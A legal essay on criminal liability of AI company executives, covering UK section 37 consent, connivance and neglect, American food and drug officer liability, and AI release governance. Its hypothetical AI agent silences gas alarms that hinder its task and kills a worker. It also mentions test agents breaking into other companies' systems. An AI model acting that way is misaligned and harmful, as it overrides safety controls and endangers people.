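# Personal criminal liability of AI company executives for safety failures they tolerated

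## How criminal law reaches the people who run a company

When a company breaks a safety law, it usually pays a fine. Many legal systems also let prosecutors charge the company's officers, meaning its directors, its chief executive and anyone else with real authority over its policy. An officer can be guilty without having touched the dangerous machine or written the faulty code. Under some statutes he is guilty if he agreed to the breach or let it continue, and under others if he failed to check. Legislatures wrote these laws mostly with factories, food and banks in mind. The laws now matter to developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because those companies test their models for dangerous faults, record what they find, and then decide whether to go ahead.

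Suppose an AI company builds an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, for operators of industrial plants. Its engineers tell the chief executive that the agent sometimes switches off a safety alarm that interferes with its task, and that they have no fix. She approves the release anyway. Months later the agent silences a gas alarm at a customer's plant and a worker dies. A prosecutor who wants to charge her has to work out which crime, if any, covers her as well as the company, and what she must have known to be guilty of it.

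### Why the company's guilt is not enough

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it, and courts convict companies fairly often. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reports over 5,000 such convictions in the year to September 2020 in its options paper *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022). That was around 0.6% of all convictions. Many were for strict liability offences, where the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone knew or intended anything.

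For other crimes, a court needs a rule for deciding whether an organisation had a guilty mind. American federal courts treat an employee's acts as the company's if the employee acted within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally looked for a person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". They now apply a wider test, which Slabe (2026) describes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* as whether a senior manager acted within the scope of her authority.

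Both rules can make a company liable for a person's conduct, but they don't make its executives liable for the company's crime. If a junior engineer falsifies a test result to win a contract, an American court may convict the company of fraud, but a chief executive who knew nothing about it has committed no fraud. Criminal law does not normally hold one person liable for another's act, so to convict her, the prosecutor needs a rule that applies to her personally.

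### Four routes to an officer

The most direct course is to show that the chief executive committed a crime herself, or helped someone else to commit one. For a death in England the obvious charge is gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum of life imprisonment. According to HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, individual directors are open to this charge if their own grossly negligent behaviour causes a death. (The separate offence of corporate manslaughter applies only to organisations, and the main penalty is a fine.)

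An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it a crime, even if the main offence is one of strict liability. The Law Commission calls the result paradoxical, because a company can be guilty despite taking care, while a director whose carelessness caused the breach is not guilty as its accomplice. A failure to act counts as encouragement only if it was capable of encouraging the offender, so a director who discovers a breach and does nothing may avoid liability as an accomplice if the employee responsible never learned that she knew.

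Derivative liability closes much of that gap. The officer's guilt depends on proof that the company committed an offence and that she was connected to it. Parliament usually creates this liability with a standard clause that makes an officer guilty of the company's offence if it happened with her consent or connivance. An officer consents if she knows what the company is doing and agrees to it, and connives if she knows and lets it continue without saying so. Some clauses, including section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, add neglect, which means failing to take a step that the officer's role required, whether or not she knew of the breach. The Law Commission found the phrase "consent or connivance" in 1,456 pieces of legislation. It sampled thirty of them, and all thirty concerned the liability of directors.

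The chief executive in the example consented to the release. She can be guilty without having known that it was unlawful, but only if the company committed an offence, because her guilt derives from the company's. This requirement is an obstacle to prosecuting executives in AI cases. Slabe argues that no existing crime clearly covers the intrusions of 2026, in which AI agents being tested broke into other companies' systems, because an AI is neither an employee nor a manager and has no guilty mind to attribute to anyone.

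Whether neglect should be enough for liability is disputed. Jeremy Horder, a criminal law professor and former Law Commissioner, objects that neglect lacks the knowing contribution that complicity normally requires. GC100, which represents senior lawyers at Britain's largest listed companies, warned that wider liability would drive good people away from boards. The Law Commission would keep neglect as a basis for liability where the company's offence is one of strict liability or negligence, and drop it where the offence requires intent, knowledge, recklessness or dishonesty. To illustrate the problem, it cites a 2015 Act on specialist printing equipment, under which a court can convict a careless director of *knowingly* supplying equipment to criminals when only an employee knew. The Commission's objection seems right, and it doesn't affect most safety law, because safety offences seldom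 require knowledge.

A legislature can also place a duty on the officer personally, so that her liability does not depend on an offence by the company. Workplace safety law in Australia and New Zealand requires each officer to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to see that the company meets its safety obligations. An officer who fails to take those steps commits an offence, and the prosecutor does not have to show that she agreed to any breach by the company. Much of the trial concerns what she asked for, read and followed up.

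Finally, executives can be liable because of the position they hold. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, courts can convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to do so, even without proof that she knew of it.

### What the officer has to have known

Crimes differ in the state of mind they require. The table lists the usual states of mind from most to least blameworthy, using the faulty alarm as the example.

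| State of mind | Meaning | The chief executive and the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Aiming at a result | She wants the agent to silence alarms, because shutdowns annoy customers |
| Knowledge | Being aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | She has read the engineers' report and knows that the agent silences alarms |
| Wilful blindness | Suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it | She hears rumours about alarms and tells the engineers to keep the test results away from her |
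| Recklessness | Being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it | She learns that the agent may silence alarms and releases it without safeguards to meet a sales target |
| Gross negligence | Conduct so far below a reasonable standard that it deserves criminal punishment | She never thinks about alarms, and sells the agent to gas plants with no safety testing at all |
| Ordinary negligence | Falling short of a reasonable standard | She orders tests but fails to notice that they leave out alarms |
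| None | Strict liability: no fault required | She orders every sensible test and none of them reveals the fault |

American law gets much of this vocabulary from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures. The Code defines four levels of culpability, which are purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the aim was to get rid of words such as "maliciously" that had no fixed meaning. States adapted the Code; the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, for instance, uses "intentionally" instead of "purposely". The Code treats wilful blindness as knowledge if the person is aware of a high probability that a fact is true, unless they actually believe it is not. "Negligently" in the Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care,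 which is more than the everyday word implies.

The Code attaches a state of mind to each element of an offence separately. The chief executive knew about the fault, but she did not know that anyone would die and presumably hoped that nobody would. If the crime requires recklessness about death, the prosecutor must show that she saw a risk of death and that taking it was unreasonable. The engineers' warning is strong evidence that she saw the risk. Her defence would mainly argue that taking it was reasonable because the alarm failures were rare, the customers had backup systems, her own experts advised going ahead, and the product prevented more accidents than it caused. Some of those arguments might be good.

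When an offence requires only negligence, prosecutors need not prove that an executive was aware of the risk, and the court compares her with a reasonable person in her position. In English manslaughter law, however, the defendant's knowledge still matters. In *R v Rose* (2017) the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of an optometrist who had failed to examine the inside of a boy's eyes a few months before he died of a condition that the examination would have revealed. The court held that the risk of death had to be serious and obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have learned by doing her job properly. By that reasoning, an AI executive who never commissions a test would seem safer from a manslaughter charge than one who commissions the test and ignores it. Neglect clauses and due diligence duties do not have this gap, which is a large part of their value to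 prosecutors.

### Who proves it, and who pays

In a criminal trial the prosecutor normally has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some statutes shift part of this burden to the defendant, which lawyers call a reverse burden. If the burden is legal, the defendant must show that her defence is more likely true than not. If it is evidential, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecutor must then disprove it.

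Under Britain's newer failure-to-prevent offences, a company is guilty if it did not stop a specified harm, unless it proves that its precautions were reasonable. The offence of failing to prevent fraud, created in 2023, works this way for large organisations. Slabe defends putting this burden of proof on the company, arguing that the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. The argument is especially strong for AI, because outsiders can rarely reconstruct what a developer's tests showed. However, the defendant in these offences is the company, and its conviction does not make any officer guilty.

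A carelessly drafted reverse burden can be too easy for a director to meet. The Law Commission cites the Video Recordings Act 1984, which provides a defence to selling an age-restricted film to a child if the accused neither knew nor had grounds to suspect the buyer's age. A director charged with neglect was not present at the sale, so the defence is always open to him.

In a civil claim, the worker's family sues for compensation and needs to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities. It will usually sue the company, whose insurer may well pay. Regulators can impose fines without a criminal conviction, and these also fall mostly on companies. Slabe objects that damages move money between two parties without marking the conduct as wrong.

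An executive can pass some of the consequences of prosecution on to her company or an insurer, but the rules vary by jurisdiction. British company law forbids a company from reimbursing a director's criminal fine, and New Zealand's workplace safety statute bans insurance against fines under it. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, a company may cover an officer's criminal fine if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think her conduct unlawful. Directors' liability insurance commonly pays for lawyers until a court finds the director guilty of deliberate wrongdoing. An executive cannot pass on a prison sentence or a disqualification order, which in Britain can bar a convicted director from running companies for up to fifteen years.

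### How a frontier AI company decides to release a model

A prosecutor looking for proof of what an AI executive knew would start with the release process. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what protections it requires when it finds them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

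The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts with automated tests of a model's abilities in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The committee can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections insufficient. The company's leadership receives the recommendation and makes the final decision.

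OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. The justification must cover the foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. This makes it unusually useful to a prosecutor, because an officer who has read it and does nothing when one of those conditions arises will struggle to argue that the condition was unforeseeable.

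Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision to named posts. Every three to six months, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both the draft and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans can proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. The report also has to explain why the benefits justify the risks. A recklessness trial would depend on whether taking those risks was reasonable, so the company will have answered that question in writing before anyone is hurt.

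Developers publish some evidence of what they know about their models' risks. A system card, released with a model, describes its tests, capabilities and known faults, and companies sometimes disclose more. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model met the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. In February Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Such statements are good evidence of what the company knew but weaker evidence against any one person, because a prosecutor would still have to show which reports the chief executive received and when.

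Reorganisation can make it harder to trace who knew about a safety problem. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records that the company dissolved its Preparedness team that month and gave the work to other groups. After such a change, a charge of neglect could depend on who had taken over the job of reporting problems to senior management. However, more people now see the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes outside organisations examining its models' alignment and its monitoring from inside the company, and Anthropic commits to showing each unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, any of whom could be a witness.

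## Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act: consent, connivance and neglect

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places general safety duties on employers across Great Britain. Section 37 lets a court convict the people in charge of a company as well as the company itself. The prosecutor must prove that the company committed a health and safety offence, and that the defendant was a "director, manager, secretary or other similar officer" or was acting as one. The prosecutor must also prove that the offence happened with the defendant's consent or connivance, or was attributable to the defendant's neglect.

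An officer convicted under section 37 is guilty of the company's own offence. The Law Commission points out that clauses like this do not create a separate, lesser crime of bad supervision, so a judge can sentence the officer to the full penalty for the offence, including prison, though a company can only be fined. The maximum for breaking the Act's general duties is two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. Until January 2009, most of these offences carried only a fine.

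According to HSE's *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, a guide for its inspectors, a director can be prosecuted even if the company is not convicted or charged, but the prosecutor must still bring evidence that the company committed an offence. This is useful when the company has collapsed after an accident. Where a sole director owns the company, the guide, which covers England and Wales, allows charges against both because they are separate legal persons. But HSE's *Proceeding against directors, etc*, the Scottish version, advises inspectors to avoid what would amount to prosecuting the same person twice.

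### The company's offence

Most section 37 cases begin with a breach of section 2 or section 3 of the Act. Section 2 protects a company's own employees, and section 3 protects anyone else the business might harm, including customers, visitors, contractors' staff and passers-by. Section 3 requires an employer to run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose these people to health or safety risks. It could protect workers in a customer's gas plant if releasing a faulty agent counts as part of how an AI developer runs its business.

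A defendant can be convicted under section 3 of the Act even if nobody was hurt. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the trustees of the Science Museum in London, whose cooling towers contained the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease. The trustees argued that the prosecutor had to show that people outside the building could have inhaled it. The court held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so it was enough that poor maintenance had created that possibility.

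The prosecutor also does not have to explain exactly what went wrong. The House of Lords settled this in *R v Chargot* (2008), the leading case on the Act. In January 2003 Shaun Riley died when the dumper truck he was driving on a farm overturned and buried him under its load. Riley was an employee of Chargot Limited, according to Horlock and Snarr, two barristers writing about the case. Investigators never established the precise cause of the accident. A jury convicted Chargot under section 2, the main contractor on the site under section 3, and a man who was a director of one company and managing director of the other under section 37. All three appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have had to identify and prove particular failures.

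The House of Lords rejected the defendants' appeal in *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), holding that sections 2 and 3 of the Act require employers to achieve a result, which is that people are safe. According to the LCCSA's note on the case, the prosecutor has a case once he proves that the company did not achieve that result, although he must give the defendants fair notice of the case against them. Under section 40, the defence must then show, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The judges thought this reverse burden compatible with the right to a fair trial. According to Casemine's summary, they compared it with other cases in which courts had accepted such a burden on people who chose to carry on a regulated business.

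The risk must be real. A few months before *Chargot*, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a headmaster whose three-year-old pupil died after jumping from playground steps, because the law is not aimed at the ordinary hazards of life. But when a company has exposed people to a serious and well-understood danger, a conviction under section 2 or 3 is comparatively easy to obtain. The harder question in a section 37 trial is usually whether the officer is also liable.

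### Who counts as an officer

A job title does not settle whether someone is an officer. *R v Boal* (1992) concerned the assistant general manager of a London bookshop, who was running it while his superior was on holiday. Inspectors found breaches of fire safety law, and prosecutors charged him under a clause in the Fire Precautions Act 1971 that closely resembles section 37. The Court of Appeal quashed his convictions. It said Parliament meant to reach people with "real authority", who have both the power and the responsibility to decide company policy, and that the clause was "not meant to strike at underlings". Someone responsible only for the daily running of a shop might well not qualify.

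A person can be liable without being a company director. In *Armour v Skeen* (1977), the defendant was the Director of Roads for Strathclyde Regional Council in Scotland. He was a council official who did not sit on any board, so he was not a director in the company-law sense. The court treated him as a manager or similar officer because he ran the department. The council had told him to write a safety policy for the department, but he had not done so, and the court attributed the council's offences to that neglect.

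HSE therefore tells inspectors to collect evidence of a suspect's position in the management structure, for example from the company's written safety policy. People too junior for section 37 may still be liable under section 7 of the Act, which requires every employee to take reasonable care.

The *Boal* test is awkward to apply in a large organisation because the person who best understands a hazard is often an engineer or site manager with no say over policy. The people who decide policy may have heard about the hazard only in a summary, or not at all. Prosecutors then have to show that someone senior knew about the hazard or should have tried to find out about it.

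### Consent and connivance

The usual definitions of consent and connivance come from *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970), a case about a gaming club company that had broken the rules on licence duty. Both require the director to be well aware of what is going on, and the only difference is that in connivance his agreement is tacit. The practical difference is small, and the Law Commission notes that jurors need not agree on which of the two they have found.

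In *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1995)*, the Court of Appeal considered how much an officer must know. The case concerned two people whose company had taken deposits from the public without the authorisation required by the Banking Act 1987. The court held that a defendant must know the material facts that make up the company's offence and must have agreed to run the business on the basis of those facts, but need not know that they amount to an offence.

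The Law Commission explains that a court can say a director "knows" his company lacks a licence it needs, even if he has never heard of the licence. He knows what the business does and that nobody has applied for permission to do it, and his mistake is about the law.

The same reasoning applies to safety. A factory director who knows that a machine has no guard, and agrees to keep it running, consents to the resulting offence even if he believes that guards are optional. Hoping that nobody would be hurt is no defence, because injury is not part of the offence. He can, however, dispute that he knew the facts. If he was told only that there had been "issues" with the machine, he may not have known that it had no guard, and the prosecutor would do better to allege neglect.

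### Neglect, and the duty to ask

In *Huckerby*, the court held that the evidence did not show neglect by the accused director. It said directors have no general duty to supervise fellow directors or to learn every detail of how the company is run. A director may properly leave a matter to a colleague or an official, and this director had no reason to distrust the person handling the licence.

This protects delegation, which is necessary to run a large company, but it leaves open when a director who has delegated something must start checking again. The Scottish courts answered this in *Wotherspoon v HM Advocate* (1978). Lord Emslie, Scotland's senior judge, said that section 37 exists mainly to punish managers who can be shown to have been responsible for the company's offence, and that the functions of the defendant's office are highly relevant to that. If the officer did not know of the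 breach, the court should ask whether the circumstances should have prompted him to check that the safety procedures were being followed.

English judges did not consistently apply this test. In October 2000 an express train derailed at Hatfield, north of London, when a cracked rail broke, and four passengers died. Prosecutors charged several directors of Railtrack, the company that owned the track, with health and safety offences. The trial judge, Mr Justice Mackay, decided that neglect meant turning a blind eye, which required a director to suspect the truth and avoid asking more for fear of an unwelcome answer. Even gross negligence was not enough for neglect. He directed the jury to acquit.

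The Court of Appeal considered that interpretation in *R v P Ltd* (2007). According to an account published by Mondaq, a six-year-old boy riding on a forklift truck in a warehouse was thrown off when it collided with another. The second truck was carrying three large stacked newspaper reels, and nobody had clamped the top one. Prosecutors charged the company and its managing director, identified only as Mr G, who also chaired the company's strategic health and safety committee. They argued that he was ultimately responsible for ensuring the company used safe systems of work.

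Before the prosecution had finished presenting its evidence, the trial judge followed the Hatfield ruling on what neglect meant. The prosecution would therefore have had to prove that Mr G suspected the dangerous practice and preferred not to find out. It appealed.

Lord Justice Latham, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, said that this put too heavy a burden on the prosecution. The Hatfield test had treated neglect as connivance, but Parliament had listed consent, connivance and neglect separately and must have meant different things by them. If neglect required turning a blind eye, the word would add almost nothing to section 37.

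The court adopted the test from *Wotherspoon*. If an officer did not know what was happening, the court asks whether the circumstances should have "put [him] on enquiry", so that he had to find out whether appropriate safety procedures were in place. The *New Law Journal*'s report of the case (2007) adds that he must have failed to take a step that his functions expressly included, or that a court would hold them to include.

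Both parts of the test matter, because a director can meet one without the other. A finance director who walks through a warehouse and sees an unclamped reel may have been put on inquiry but had no responsibility for loading. A managing director who chairs the safety committee can hardly deny that checking was his job, but he might show that the reports he received were all reassuring and that he had no reason to doubt them. In *Regina v P Ltd and Another*, the Court of Appeal did not decide whether Mr G was guilty. It sent the case back because the trial judge should have heard the prosecution's evidence before ruling.

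The circumstances that put an officer on inquiry vary from case to case, but HSE's questions for inspectors give a good idea of them. The questions cover whether anyone had previously warned or advised the officer, whether anyone had advised the company, whether the officer had effective control over the matter, and whether he failed to take an obvious step. Near misses and unanswered complaints would plainly count too. The more of these circumstances there are, the less it helps an officer to say that he had delegated the work to a colleague.

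The Law Commission cites a 2012 case, *Motor Depot v Kingston upon Hull*, for the rule that a court may assume that a particular duty lay with the managing director unless he shows that it lay elsewhere. HSE also warns that the courts have ruled out a defence for directors who arrange their organisation's business so that they remain ignorant of facts that would have obliged them to act.

Connivance and neglect overlap when a chief executive has tolerated a danger. If she read a warning and said nothing, she connived. If she did not read a warning she received, or read enough to be worried and asked nothing further, she was probably neglectful. The prosecutor can put both to the jury as alternatives, which makes a section 37 charge much harder to defeat by disputing what she understood at the time.

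### How distance from the work affects the proof

The managing director in *Chargot* complained that nobody had identified what he personally had done wrong. Prosecutors had charged him with consent, connivance or neglect without choosing between them, and he said the jury had received no adequate guidance on what those words meant. The House of Lords upheld his conviction. He had described his direct involvement in the work in a statement to investigators, and the jury could infer from it that he had been at least neglectful.

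Lord Hope, who gave the main speech, said there was no fixed rule about how much a prosecutor must prove against an officer. If the officer was in daily contact with the work and the danger arose from something under his control, the prosecutor might need to prove little more than the company's offence. If he worked far away and others directed what happened on site, the prosecutor might need detailed evidence about him, and would have to give him fair notice of it.

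A Scottish appeal shows how little it can take to convict a director who is close to the work. Mr Bowie, the only director of Precision Decorating Services, agreed a contract that required a cherry picker, a mobile platform for working at height. He hired the machine and engaged a man to operate it. According to Scottish Legal News' *Director of decorating company convicted of negligence resulting in employee death*, Mr Bowie was there when the job began and could see that nothing separated the machine from traffic. The operator died. The Sheriff Appeal Court held that the danger was obvious and upheld the conviction for neglect, adding that "any degree of attributability will suffice" to connect a director's neglect with the company's offence. The Law Society of Scotland's *Health and safety failings behind the corporate veil* explains that the court followed the principle that control and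 responsibility matter more than job title.

Few prosecutors will have such a simple case against the head of a large company. Somebody else will have signed the contract, hired the equipment and chosen the operator, and several layers of management will separate that person from the boardroom. The prosecutor will need emails, minutes or witnesses to connect the officer to the danger.

*Chargot* can also be criticised as unfair to officers who are close to the work. A jury may infer neglect from such an officer's control over the site and the danger to someone there, without anyone naming a step he should have taken. That is hard to reconcile with *R v P Ltd*, where the test was entirely about steps within the officer's functions. It is reasonable to ask an officer who ran a site to explain how he ran it, but in a fair trial he would normally be told what he is accused of failing to do.

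### How many directors are prosecuted, and which ones

HSE brings few prosecutions under section 37. In 2018–19 it brought 29 and obtained 23 convictions, according to the trade magazine SHP. Nine of the convicted officers received custodial sentences, ranging from suspended terms to ten months in prison. Section 37 cases made up about one in fourteen of the 394 cases HSE prosecuted that year, a total that the British Safety Council's *Prosecutions for safety breaches reach record low* describes as the lowest for five years.

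The number of people charged under section 37 varies widely from year to year. Cedrec's *More prosecutions for senior managers* (2012) reports that 43 directors, senior managers and company secretaries were charged in 2010–11, the most in twelve years. The lowest annual figure in that period was 10. HSE's total prosecutions have since fallen further. It completed 246 in 2024–25, with a 96% conviction rate, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. If directors still made up the same share as in 2018–19, there would be about eighteen section 37 cases a year across Great Britain.

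Most sentences are well below the two-year maximum that Hill Dickinson's *Half a century of safety enforcement* (2025) gives for directors. Hill Dickinson's *HSE fines and enforcement update* describes two directors prosecuted alongside their companies. One received a modest fine and the other a suspended prison sentence, and the court disqualified one of them from running companies for three years.

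The directors in these cases mostly come from small firms. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) lists the 25 companies convicted of corporate manslaughter by April 2017, all but one of them small or medium-sized. These cases are unusual because each involved a death and a gross failure by the company, but prosecuting the people in charge should be easiest to justify in such cases. In ten of the 25, a director was also convicted of a health and safety offence, and in five a director was disqualified. Only two led to a director's conviction for gross negligence manslaughter, a separate and much graver crime.

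The case of Pyranha Mouldings, a canoe maker with about 100 staff, illustrates how prosecutors distinguish between a company's directors. An employee died inside an industrial oven in 2010. The company had carried out no risk assessments and had not trained its staff properly on the new ovens. Prosecutors dropped the safety charges against the managing director, but the technical director, who had designed the oven, was convicted under section 37, fined £25,000 and given a nine-month suspended sentence. This outcome is consistent with *Chargot*, since he was the director closest to the danger.

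Sometimes only the personal fine is substantial. Mobile Sweepers, whose employee was crushed under a road-sweeping truck, had assets of about £12,000, and the court fined it £8,000. Its sole director pleaded guilty to a safety offence, had to pay £183,000 and was disqualified for five years.

In other cases directors have escaped because their companies pleaded guilty. Lion Steel, a manufacturer with around 140 employees, was prosecuted after a man fell through a factory roof in 2008. Three directors faced manslaughter and section 37 charges. The prosecution relied heavily on letters from insurers, brokers and safety consultants who had raised concerns about the company over six years. Under cross-examination, a director of the insurance brokers admitted that such warnings are often "hyped up" to get clients' attention, although they look like the kind of evidence that should put a director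 on inquiry.

Before the trial, the company had offered to plead guilty to corporate manslaughter if prosecutors dropped the case against its directors, but the prosecutors refused. During the trial, the judge ruled that there was no case to answer on two of the manslaughter charges and one of the section 37 charges. Prosecutors then accepted the offer, and all three directors went free while the company paid £480,000. After an eleven-year-old girl was killed on a banana boat ride, a director of Prince's Sporting Club faced a section 37 charge, which also ended once the company pleaded guilty.

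Small firms are so prominent probably because the owner usually ran the job himself, whereas the evidence against a senior executive has to be pieced together from documents. The Fraud Lawyers Association told the Law Commission that a small company is easier to convict because its directors are plainly its directing mind, and that this makes it easier to go on to convict the directors. That explains little about section 37, because the general safety duties don't require a guilty mind, and a prosecutor can prove a breach by a multinational in the same way as one by a builder with eight employees.

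HSE's caution may contribute. In its guidance, HSE accepts that when a company commits an offence, somebody in management has probably failed too, but it tells inspectors not to prosecute automatically and to bring cases that other senior managers would see as justified. It fears that ill-judged prosecutions would make executives refuse to accept explicit responsibility for safety. This worry is sensible because workers, as well as prosecutors, benefit when a named person has a clear duty.

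### Should neglect be enough?

The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts* (2010) proposed removing neglect from the clauses that make directors guilty of a company's crime, leaving only consent and connivance. It argued that if one person's guilt depends on an offence by another, he should at least have been aware of the other's wrongdoing.

Much of the Commission's case was that a director convicted for neglect has the company's offence on his record, whatever that offence is. Its most striking example was the Protection of Children Act 1978, under which a director of a photography business could be convicted of taking indecent photographs of children when he had taken none and had no idea that anyone else had. The Commission also found no principle behind Parliament's choices about when to include neglect. The Fraud Act 2006 covers only consent and connivance, but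 the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 adds neglect, even for a market-rigging offence that the company itself can commit only knowingly, dishonestly or recklessly.

As a possible replacement, the Commission suggested a separate offence of negligently failing to prevent the company's crime. This would more accurately describe what a careless director did. But it would apply only if the company had been convicted, so prosecutors would lose one of section 37's practical advantages, the ability to pursue a director when the company is no longer worth prosecuting.

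The paper also warned that a large company might protect its reputation by choosing an individual as a scapegoat and giving prosecutors the evidence against him. Everyone would then be satisfied, and the company's procedures would stay the same. In Lion Steel, by contrast, the company took the conviction and its directors went free. Which outcome is more likely probably depends on whether the directors control the company's defence, so an executive whom a large company has already dismissed has good reason to fear being made the scapegoat.

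Tombs and Whyte (2011), in *Corporate or criminal?*, strongly objected to the 2010 paper's starting assumption that regulators should rely less on criminal law. They argued that corporations had long not been held to account for their crimes, and warned that prosecuting them even less would be dangerous. The figures for section 37 support them to some extent. Even a busy year brings only a few dozen cases, mostly against people who run small businesses, so it is not obvious that the law is too harsh on directors of large companies.

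By 2022 the Commission had changed its view and supported keeping neglect as a ground for directors' liability for offences of strict liability and negligence, which include breaches of the general duties in the 1974 Act. Its reason was that accomplice liability does not reach careless directors. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major corporate crime, had also supported keeping the existing clauses, because they catch directors who bear real responsibility but are not accomplices.

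The later view of section 37 is the better one. The complaint about labels is weak here, because convicting a director of exposing workers to danger does not imply that he wanted to hurt them, or even that he knew of the danger. The 2010 paper's own scheme would also have allowed crimes of negligence involving grave harm or a risk of it, which much of safety law addresses. Since *R v P Ltd*, prosecutors must ordinarily do more than prove that the officer was an imperfect manager; they must show that something should have prompted him to check and that checking was part of his job.

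Prison for neglect is harder to defend. Parliament has kept neglect in section 37 with the same two-year maximum as consent and connivance, so a director who merely should have asked whether a machine had a guard faces the same maximum as one who knew it had none. Judges do distinguish between them when sentencing. When the Commission considered making directors liable for negligently allowing failure-to-prevent offences, it doubted that they should face prison at all, because they would be so much less culpable. It was also unhappy with the chain of causation, since a director would be answering for his own carelessness in letting his company fail to stop somebody else's crime. The chain is shorter under section 37, because the company's offence is the unsafe work itself.

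## American food and drug law: executives convicted without proof of knowledge

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine in American food and drug law, an officer's power to prevent a violation can be enough for a conviction. Prosecutors do not have to show that something should have prompted the officer to check, as British prosecutors ordinarily must when they allege neglect by a director.

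The doctrine comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which makes it a crime to ship "adulterated" or "misbranded" food or drugs across state lines, or to cause someone else to do so. Food is adulterated if it is filthy or rotten, or if a company kept it in conditions where it might have become contaminated, even if nobody fell ill. A first violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, and the prosecutor does not have to prove any state of mind. The same conduct is a felony, punishable by up to three years, if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead, or already had a conviction under the Act.

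### Dotterweich and the customers who could not protect themselves

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company with two counts of shipping misbranded drugs and one of shipping an adulterated drug. The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. According to UNODC's *Case Law Database*, he received a $500 fine on each count, with two of the fines suspended, and 60 days' probation.

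An appeals court reversed the conviction. The Act protected dealers who had a written guarantee from their supplier that the goods were lawful, and the judges thought that only the business would obtain one. They concluded that Congress had meant to punish only the business, unless the company was merely a front for an individual.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Act dealt with dangers that are "largely beyond self-protection" under modern industrial conditions. A customer cannot tell what is in a pill by looking at it. He reasoned that somebody has to bear the risk of an innocent mistake, and that Congress had chosen the people who at least had the opportunity to find out about the goods. Frankfurter also worried that if courts could punish only companies, some companies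 would treat the fine as a licence fee for illegal business.

The Court held that everyone with "a responsible share" in the forbidden shipment was guilty, but it refused to say who that included. Frankfurter thought a definition "too treacherous" and preferred to trust prosecutors, judges and juries. The jury's failure to convict the company did not matter either. Jurors might have believed that the man in charge should be punished himself, because a fine on the company would only add to its cost of doing business.

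Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that nobody had shown, or even claimed, that Dotterweich knew about the shipments. He argued that guilt is personal and that Congress must use plain words if it wants to depart from that principle. Congress knew how to write such words, since an early version of the 1938 Act had expressly covered officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts, but it had deleted the clause. Frankfurter answered that officers had already been liable under the 1906 Act, and that Congress had passed the new one to make the law tougher.

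The drafting history is ambiguous, but Murphy's complaint about fair warning is a good one. An executive who read the Act in 1942 could not tell whether it covered him, and the Supreme Court's decision did little to clarify this.

### Park and the rats in the warehouse

John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses, from its headquarters in Philadelphia. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told him by letter that rodents were nesting among the flour in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at Acme's Baltimore warehouse. They found droppings along the basement walls and in a room where meat was hanging, and a rodent-chewed hole in a bale of lime jelly.

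The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. It said the infestation had obviously lasted a long time, and the company had either failed to notice it or ignored it. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner, but they still found contaminated food.

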